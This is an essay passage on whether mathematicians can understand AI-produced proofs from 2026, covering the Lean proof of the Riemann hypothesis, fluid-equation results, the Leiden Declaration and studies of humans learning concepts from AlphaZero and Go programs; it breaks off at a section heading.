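Mathematicians have long rewarded the first stage and neglected the rest. Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career in *The fall of the theorem economy*. One of his best results, Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint, was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he later used one of its definitions as a "magic ingredient" in solving a classical problem about groups of symmetries, and that theorem made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the problem "a social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

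Bessis says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions are worth nothing and expository work counts against you. He quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy: "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." Bessis once announced a theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to do so. A company that announces hundreds of results at once could remove that incentive across whole fields, much as Thurston did in foliations.

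Rewarding people for proving theorems did less harm when only someone who understood a subject could prove a hard theorem in it. Tao sees the change as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) quotes a declaration on the same theme, signed by almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medal winners. The declaration describes problem-solving as only a tool and proxy for understanding, and warns that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground.

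The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) responds to these worries with recommendations. A working group wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, credit earlier work and take full responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. It asks professional organisations to insist on peer review, which a press release cannot replace. The declaration also holds that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument.

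The declaration takes a milder position on understanding than Tao does. It says that proofs give people both certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true, but it says only that organisations "might" require human descriptions of a machine's central arguments. No one, including AI companies, has to follow its recommendations.

The most severe version of the view comes from DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979 the two computer scientists and their colleague Alan Perlis argued that a theorem counts as true only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their work. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution, and say that separating solving from understanding produces "dead logical artifacts". But the day after the release of the Riemann proof, the organisations behind Lean and its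 main library announced that they had "full confidence" in it, as Landymore reports, although nobody had read it. The 1979 argument therefore holds only in part, since people evidently can become sure of a theorem without the social process it describes, but still need that process to learn anything from the theorem.

### Does this change the meaning of "proof"?

An obvious objection is that mathematicians are changing the standard of proof now that machines can meet it. Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements that each follow by fixed rules, and his definition soon became the accepted one. According to Nesterov, it let mathematicians boast that theirs was the only field that dealt in completely objective truth. Machines now meet Hilbert's standard better than people ever did, and some mathematicians respond by asking for something else. The publisher of De Toffoli and Duede's article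 on the Riemann proof even advertises "a radical new definition" of proof in its summary.

But the demand for understanding is much older than the machines. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, traces it to Henri Poincaré, who wrote that understanding a theory requires knowing the reasons for choosing a route, not just that nothing blocks it. Haken told a congress in 1978, two years after the four-colour proof, that the computer could print the full formal proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Nesterov himself calls the boast about absolute proof "a convenient lie", since mathematicians never wrote their papers in Hilbert's form.

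Defenders of the view also apply their standard to work by people. Cohn's main example of a solution that has not served its purpose is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that the proof has a serious gap. Even assuming the proof is correct, Cohn thinks it has had much less impact than it should, because the wider mathematical community could not fully understand it.

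The objection is wrong that this view invents a new standard, but it is right about the word "proved". Mathematicians have called the four-colour theorem proved for decades, although no one has surveyed its proof, and it would be odd not to say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved it, and people do not yet understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that description without giving up anything important, since they call the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result a genuine contribution.

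Some mathematicians want to deny machines credit. The Leiden Declaration says that credit and responsibility should belong only to humans, so a machine would get no credit even if it explained its proofs beautifully. András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many recent statements confuse fears about jobs, which he shares, with the question of what mathematical research is for. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no point in leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

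### When people only need the answer

A more serious objection is that an answer can be very useful even if nobody understands why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast method for testing whether a number is prime. It puts the number through a series of quick calculations that every prime passes. If a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true, every number that is not prime fails at least one calculation in a fairly short series. For a hundred-digit number, about 106,000 calculations are enough. Claude's proof covers the generalised form, so people can now rely on Miller's method even if no one ever understands the proof. Other tests with a guarantee already existed, but number theorists had also proved many other results that depended on the hypothesis, and Claude's proof established all of them at once.

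Thurston allowed for this, writing that people sometimes need an accepted result only so that they can quote it and rely on it. The case is harder for Cohn, who says that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. He can fairly reply that the answer was useful only because Miller and others had worked out what would follow from it, which they could not have done without understanding the statement of the hypothesis and a good deal of number theory. But they did not need to understand a proof of the hypothesis, since none existed. Cohn's argument shows that people have to understand the question and what to do with the answer, but not that they always have to understand why the answer is right.

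Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but forbid it to prove Theorem A. He thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof teaches him nothing. He agrees with most of what Bessis and Tao say but hesitates to treat all theorem-proving as a proxy for something else. He also doubts that anyone could rank all proofs from good to bad, because a long, ugly proof and a short, conceptual one can accomplish different things.

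Yet Idrissi most values creating concepts and explaining why things are true. He imagines an AI settling a question that has bothered him for years about configuration spaces, which describe all the ways of placing several points so that no two coincide. He would certainly be interested, but he would not consider the work "done" if the proof were a huge list of separate cases or used a construction he didn't understand. He presents this as a matter of taste and adds that an applied mathematician may have other priorities. Someone who holds this form of the view can use a machine's result while still looking for why it is true.

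### Who has to repair the output

On this view, when people fail the inverse test, the output is at fault and its maker should fix it. When buyers can't make sense of a machine's instruction manual, people blame the manual, not the limits of the human mind. Thurston likewise found fault with his own papers on foliations, and he was able to teach his next subject because he changed how he wrote.

Some evidence suggests that the obscurity of machine proofs is a fault of this kind. Gamburd observes that nothing in the training of these systems favours a legible proof over an illegible one. The main reward depends on the proof checker's verdict. Developers chose that reward and could add one for legibility. Alpöge released no paper explaining the Riemann proof. Landymore quotes him as saying that he "can't produce anything readable anyway", although Alpöge also expects most of what he released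 to turn out to be unnecessary.

But an output is faulty only if a better version is possible. Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read. He thinks people could presumably still read OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, but he expects machines to produce proofs before long that are too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime. If such a proof had no simpler form, its maker could not fix it, and it would be evidence of a limit on human understanding. Thurston, Cohn and Tao give reasons for wanting an intelligible proof, but showing that one always exists takes a further argument, such as Deutsch's.

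The maker also cannot finish the output alone, because readers have to work to understand it. Cohn argues that no teacher, book or video can give people more than a superficial understanding unless they explore the ideas for themselves. Readers told Thurston that his notes were beautiful, and that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section. Tao thinks an explanation can be too smooth. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies, whereas a polished AI text may present the routine and the hard steps as equally easy. When he was young, Tao came to understand how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers and scribbling frustrated notes on the pages.

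## Is the obstacle the idea or the writing? The AI proofs of 2026

A good writer can fix a proof that is obscure only because of how it was written, without adding any mathematics, but no rewriting will make a proof understandable if its ideas are beyond people. The AI proofs of 2026 let us compare these two explanations, because they came out in very different forms and mathematicians have made much more progress in understanding some than others. The comparison is rough, since nobody assigned theorems to forms at random and the most famous theorem also came with the least readable proof.

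### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 100-by-100 grid of 10,000 points with neighbours one unit apart has 19,800 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart raises the count to 56,248. Each point is now one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and from those three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With more points, even finer grids do better, but the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than the number of points.

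Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, settling a question that had been open for 80 years, according to De Toffoli and Duede. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). Some specialists could therefore follow the argument almost at once.

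The second counterexample concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map enlarges a tiny region around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map of this kind has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, another map of this kind undoes it.

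By July 2026 a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Over the complex numbers, any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so a person can confirm one by computing a determinant and checking that two given points go to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. The check shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain where the formulas came from. *Digestion*, in Tao's title, is mathematicians' word for turning a correct but obscure result into one that people understand.

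### Fluids, and Tao's ranking

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, consists of a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. A determined specialist can read a paper of that length. But the paper and the Lean code differ at several steps, so readers still have to judge the paper themselves, even with the Lean check.

In the same month Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a related result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. AI had also contributed a good deal to this result. They had spent several weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, and Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao by phone. The call is good evidence that at least one author understood the proof, and that its ideas were few enough to explain in conversation.

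On 20 November Alpöge announced three more results, two of them with colleagues. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed them from the best digested to the least.

- Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. They wrote a paper that people can read, with a Lean version.
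- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao calls their paper "technically human-readable" and its general strategy broadly clear, but thinks that a properly written proof will take more work.
- Alpöge proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis and released only Lean code.

The strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof is easy to understand without the details. The first step is to construct, by computer, an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Suppose each repetition is half the size of the last and twice as fast, so that it takes a quarter of the time. If the first lasts one second, all of them together last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit in that time. The second step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Specialists had thought this approach might work.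 Someone who knows the strategy can explain why the fluid's speed becomes infinite, but could not find a mistake in the details of the proof.

All three results share an author, relied heavily on AI and have Lean proofs. People have best understood the one whose authors did the most to write it up, as we would expect if the writing were the main obstacle. But the subjects differ too. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof draws on the full power of two very demanding areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program is a huge web of links between number theory and highly symmetrical functions, and arithmetic geometry studies whole-number equations through the shapes they define. Most mathematicians would find even a beautifully written version difficult.

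### Claude rewrites an OpenAI paper

OpenAI's October release is a better test of the writing because it contained so many papers from one source. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, slightly above the 372 problems mentioned earlier, and says most came from a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls calling the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics.

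Few people could read the results. McBurnett downloaded every Lean proof in the release and checked that each was internally consistent, but says he did not understand any of them. In a post on the social network Mathstodon twelve days after the release, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a commentator's complaint that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts.

The same commentator wrote about Lance Fortnow, one of the computer scientists behind the method of checking a claim with random questions. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to some problems. He got one, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI had not itself asked Claude to do this.

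This is the clearest case in which the writing was at fault. The theorem stayed the same and nobody had to discover anything new. A rival company's model, which had not found the proof, wrote a clearer account of it. But this is only one paper, and Fortnow had the expertise to judge whether the new version was better. Nobody tested what its readers had learnt. The commentator expected people eventually to read and understand the October proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, but said each step would take time.

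### Simpler proofs about 3-SAT within days

Later in October, researchers simplified both the mathematics and the wording of an AI result. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", each with at most three letters, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of true and false takes twice as long for each extra letter. With better methods, the work doubles only after several extra letters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that such improvement has a limit. Every method would have some hard cases in which, on average, a fixed number of extra letters is enough to double the work.

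OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and the company released the refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October. Under the new method, the number of extra letters needed to double the work keeps growing as the lists get longer. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of it ten days earlier without human input. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

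Mathematicians took 84 years to get from the first proofs of the prime number theorem to Newman's short one. Here the first simplifications took less than two weeks. They are better evidence of understanding than a rewritten paper, because removing part of a proof usually requires knowing what that part was for. The researchers may have had help from AI, so it is hard to say how much of the understanding was theirs. Either way, the first published proof was more complicated than necessary, and its complexity poorly predicted how difficult the result would remain.

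### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann proof is the hardest case. Alpöge released it on 20 November as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. People who write Lean code usually leave comments explaining what each part is for, but this code had practically none.

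Computers checked the proof quickly. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that every file had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. The independent checker nanoda then accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the software's maintainers certified both the statement and the proof after satisfying themselves on each of Buzzard's four questions. They looked forward to later work explaining the new ideas.

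A person reading the code would be much slower. Even at a very optimistic ten seconds a line, 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job.

Many early reports also gave a wrong page count. In his note Alpöge wrote that the version in ordinary language came to more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be inappropriate to publish such unreadable "slop". Häggström called the length monstrous, and Maier quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who was more surprised by it than by the claim itself. Three days later Alpöge withdrew the figure. Landymore reports that he called it a joke, saying that he finds big numbers extremely funny. Landymore gives the true length as about 60,000 pages, which would take five years to read full-time at ten minutes a page.

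The Riemann proof could have been released in a different form. Earlier in the year, Claude found a lesser result about the zeta function while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model proposed writing up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked through the result to see how it related to earlier research, while another staff member produced a Lean version with Claude. By contrast, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof before he had mastered it. Two days after the release, Maier said that nobody, including its author, could explain the proof from end to end.

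### The idea behind the Riemann proof

People do know roughly how the argument works. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in a formula for how many primes there are up to a given number. The formula, called the logarithmic integral, is more accurate than the one in the prime number theorem. It predicts 78,628 primes up to a million, about 130 too many. Up to a billion, it predicts about 1,700 too many, out of nearly 51 million. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which is 1,000 for a million and about 31,600 for a billion.

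In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove a similar statement about the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. His method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, even counting repeated zeros each time they occur. The polynomial (*x* − 2)³, for example, has the zero 2 three times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has every solution of the equation as a zero many times. If its degree is 100 and each solution is a zero ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions.

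A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, so mathematicians can detect it by differentiating. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear how to do the same for primes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the paragraph where Alpöge explains what replaced differentiation. The new proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, constructions that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link stands in for one repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Each extra link gains the same amount, but the errors build up faster as the chain gets longer, and the two balance at about this length. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

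*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three steps.

1. The chains lead to a bound on certain weighted counts of primes, after subtracting what one would expect. In some stretches of numbers, however far out, these counts never rise much above √*x*. If a stretch starts at ten thousand, it runs to a million.
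2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, where numbers have real part ½, the counts would have to break through this ceiling. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left either, and all of them lie on the line.

Mathematicians already understood the second and third steps well. All the difficulty is in the first, which takes up most of the guide's fourteen components and uses methods from several specialised fields. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

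A reader of this outline could tell someone else what kind of proof it is. Of the grades of understanding set out at the start, this ability covers a small part of *explain* and none of *extend*. But it counts against the idea that the proof rests on something no human can think about. The central suggestion fits in a sentence and adapts a method that Stepanov invented half a century ago.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

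Volunteers started analysing the code within hours. *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes hundreds of people joining an online forum until its server crashed. Groups formed to check the proof and then to shorten it, mostly with AI, and within a week they had cut or compressed millions of lines. Rohan Arun, a technology entrepreneur in San Francisco, organised more than 100 collaborators, whose AI agents removed about half a million lines. According to Kevin Buzzard, the model had in places taken long detours and derived results it never used.

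Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that when one of these groups deleted everything the final theorem never refers to, the code shrank by only about 8%, and the group could not get the shortened version to compile. The group also found that the final argument makes up just 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

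This makes the length less alarming. A Lean proof has to include every result it relies on that Lean's library lacks, even those a research paper could cite from a textbook. A number theorist who already knows those theories could skip their Lean versions. The remaining 6.6% is about 1.15 million lines, which would take about a year and a half to read at the pace assumed earlier.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a proof of the same theorems, completely rewritten with Claude. It comes in a compact edition and a longer one with explanations and a guide for human readers.

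| Version | Lines of code | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17 million | 47,000 hours, or 24 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 833 hours, or 5 months |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 211 hours, or 5 weeks |

Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day, and six separate kernels accepted it. It had taken five days to establish that more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, as Alpöge had expected.

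But a shorter program is not always clearer. The compact edition is short because its authors aimed for the fewest lines, and ten seconds is probably much too little for a line of such dense code. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to a mathematical text of under 1,300 pages, assuming that the original corresponds to 250,000. With the corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. That is probably too low, because Rubinstein has already written 265 pages on the original proof without completing the argument.

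王 also reports some unease about who did the shortening. Buzzard commented on the unfair advantages of technology companies, since Anthropic's team joined last and overtook all the volunteers with better models and far more computing power. The mathematician Emily Riehl found the lack of transparency about the discovery troubling. She also pointed out that amateurs had contributed to research at the highest level, and that anyone can check or simplify a proof written in Lean. Still, if the fastest way to make a machine's proof readable is to ask the company that built the machine, outsiders depend on that company both to produce the proof and to make it understandable.

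### How far the readers had got by December

The most detailed attempt to explain the proof is Rubinstein's guide, which he writes with the help of three AI models. He covers only the Riemann zeta function, not the generalised hypothesis, and aims for the style of classical number theory. The first version came out a day after the release and had 164 pages, and the second followed a day later with 265.

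The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, and works out the simplest case in full. It does not yet prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader can learn why the theorem would follow from them but has to take them on trust. That reader is still better off than one facing 17 million lines without comments, because they know exactly what is missing.

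Specialists have also begun to teach one another, as the number theorist Jack Thorne did in the Cambridge lecture that Plus Maths describes. Predictions differ on how soon they will fully understand the proof. Alpöge wrote on the day of release that he expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and he plans to write it up properly and give talks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Both may be right, since the code has already shrunk a great deal but the thirteen hypotheses remain.

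The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not pay for a machine-checked proof alone. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. This rule makes the prize depend on an inverse Turing test, though the institute will have to decide how many mathematicians must understand the proof, and how well.

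### A readable draft with mistakes

A second attempt at a proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day, in almost the opposite condition. Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had been working on for more than a decade. Vakil had planned to wait another year, but the news from Anthropic forced him to post it early. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself described the draft as far from ready. At ten minutes a page, a specialist could read it in about a month.

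Several readers, with the help of AI models, found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. He had written it for people, so a reader can see what each step is meant to achieve, point to a page and object. The clear writing did not prevent mistakes, but it made them easier to find.

Mathematicians have usually read difficult proofs closely to check whether they are right, and learnt the ideas along the way. Computers have already checked the Lean proof, so the only reason left to read it is to learn from it, which busy people may find less pressing. But if AI models can find the weak points of a 940-page argument in an afternoon, they can probably help people find the important points of a correct one.

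### Why these cases may be easier than later ones

People have made good progress on the proofs they have had the most time to study. Experts could follow the unit distance proof from the start, Tao wrote up the Jacobian counterexample, and simpler proofs replaced the first refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This supports the view that much of the obscurity was bad writing or needless complication. It is not known whether the rest can be cleared up. The Riemann proof was only two weeks old at the start of December, far too recent for its remaining difficulty to count as evidence of a limit on what people can understand.

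The choice of problems also matters. Earlier in the year, one could suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky rightly argues that this doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it decades in advance as the result to watch for. But another selection effect remains, because people posed all of these problems in terms they already understood, and had often built large theories around them before any machine worked on them.

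The proofs build on human work. The Riemann proof descends from Stepanov's argument and depends on fifty years of number theory, and the Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that specialists had already considered. Such cases test whether people can cope with length, quantity and poor writing, but hardly test whether they can cope with unfamiliar concepts, the main worry of those who believe in a permanent limit. A harder test would be a result where a machine had chosen both the question and the concepts, and no mathematician already knew most of the background.

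For now, progress on Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses is easier to track. If he and others prove them in language that number theorists can use, the obstacle was the writing. If most of them still have no readable proof after good mathematicians have worked on them for years with good AI models, people who expect a limit to human understanding will have their first serious example.

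## Can machines teach people what they have found?

Board games are better than the AI proofs of 2026 for testing whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has formed. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays far better than any person. Chess and Go programs can also estimate the chance of winning from any position, so researchers can measure whether people play better after studying with one. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be explained, they should be able to learn whatever such a program has discovered, provided somebody can find it and explain it.

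### Whether a chess program has concepts of its own

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaZero's neural network contains many concepts familiar to human chess players. These concepts emerged during training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nobody had programmed them in.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its network. In the deeper layers, which drive the program's stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. They call the deeper representations "alien", but the lower accuracy shows only that their method had trouble finding familiar concepts there,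 not that the layers contain unfamiliar ones.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first version 2023) looked directly for unfamiliar concepts. Using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games, they estimated how many independent patterns of activity each kind of game produced in AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. In the next layer, both produced 64. The number of patterns is only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, but the researchers used it to choose which layers to search.

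### How to extract a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Before each move, the search finds one line of play that it rates highest and many that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is usually a reason for this ranking, and that the reason appears as a difference in the network's activity between the highest-rated line and the others.

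One of the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers that change with the position on the board. They defined a concept as a set of weights on these numbers. At every step, the weighted total must be higher in the preferred line than in a worse one, or lower if the plan is to avoid something.

For example, suppose the layer had only three numbers. In the preferred line they are 2, 5, 1 after one move and 3, 6, 1 after the next. In a worse line they are 2, 3, 1 and then 3, 4, 2. Giving the middle number a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 separates the two lines at both steps, since 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 4. The researchers wanted each concept to contain nothing superfluous, so they looked for the smallest weights that separate the lines, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

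The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. They then searched for other positions in which the same weights separated the best line from a worse one. These positions became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. At this stage, each concept had examples but no name or description, and nobody knew what it was about.

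### What the filters removed

Many of the concepts found this way were useless for teaching because they were already well known or applied to only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another AI could learn each concept.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It learnt the concept faster this way than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But it also improved more on random positions after training on the puzzles than after training on random positions, so the puzzles may have helped partly because they were better training material in general.

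This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. A further test compared how well one could rebuild each remaining concept's weights from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games matched better. It removed another 27.1% of those left, so about 17 of every thousand candidates passed both tests.

A concept could be discarded because it applied to only one position, because even weak versions of AlphaZero already knew it, or because the student could not learn it. Schut and colleagues do not give a separate figure for each reason, so we cannot use the 97.6% to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond teaching. The student was also a program that learned only from examples, so a person given a good explanation might learn concepts that it could not, and might fail to learn others that it did. The discarded concepts may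 include good chess ideas that no human could learn, and the study would not have identified them.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. They chose players this strong because a new idea is easiest to learn for someone who already knows nearly everything related to it.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which gave moves and continuations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

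| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter around Black's king, and several moves later White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its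 four puzzles before instruction and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

The results are encouraging, but they come from four people and about a hundred answers, and Grandmaster 1 accounts for nearly half of the overall gain. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would then be less than three times the standard error instead of seven times, which makes the evidence suggestive but much weaker.

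The study also had no human control group, although the researchers had compared AI students taught with a concept's puzzles to AI students taught with random positions. A grandmaster who spent the same hours on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved just as much, by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong look for strange moves anyway. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

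Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, it is hard to say what they learnt. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to improve the position of one's pieces, but they warn that this may not capture it and that it is not obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common. A player who solves new puzzles can extend an idea to new cases, and the grandmasters may have done so before anyone could explain the idea. People often learn a craft by watching an expert until they can do what the expert does. This is a real form of understanding, but it is hard to pass on in a book.

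### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers many more people. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game.

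*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one that KataGo, a later program, would have chosen. If KataGo's choice gave a 55% chance of winning and the human move gave 52%, the human move was three points worse and scored 97 out of 100.

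Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. A game that first did this at move 10 scored 50, and one that first did it at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of professional Go play had hardly changed in 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017, and players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game. Before then, a novel move scored on average about 0.61 points lower than a familiar move by the same player at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, so the difference between them almost disappeared.

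### Did they learn reasons or copy moves?

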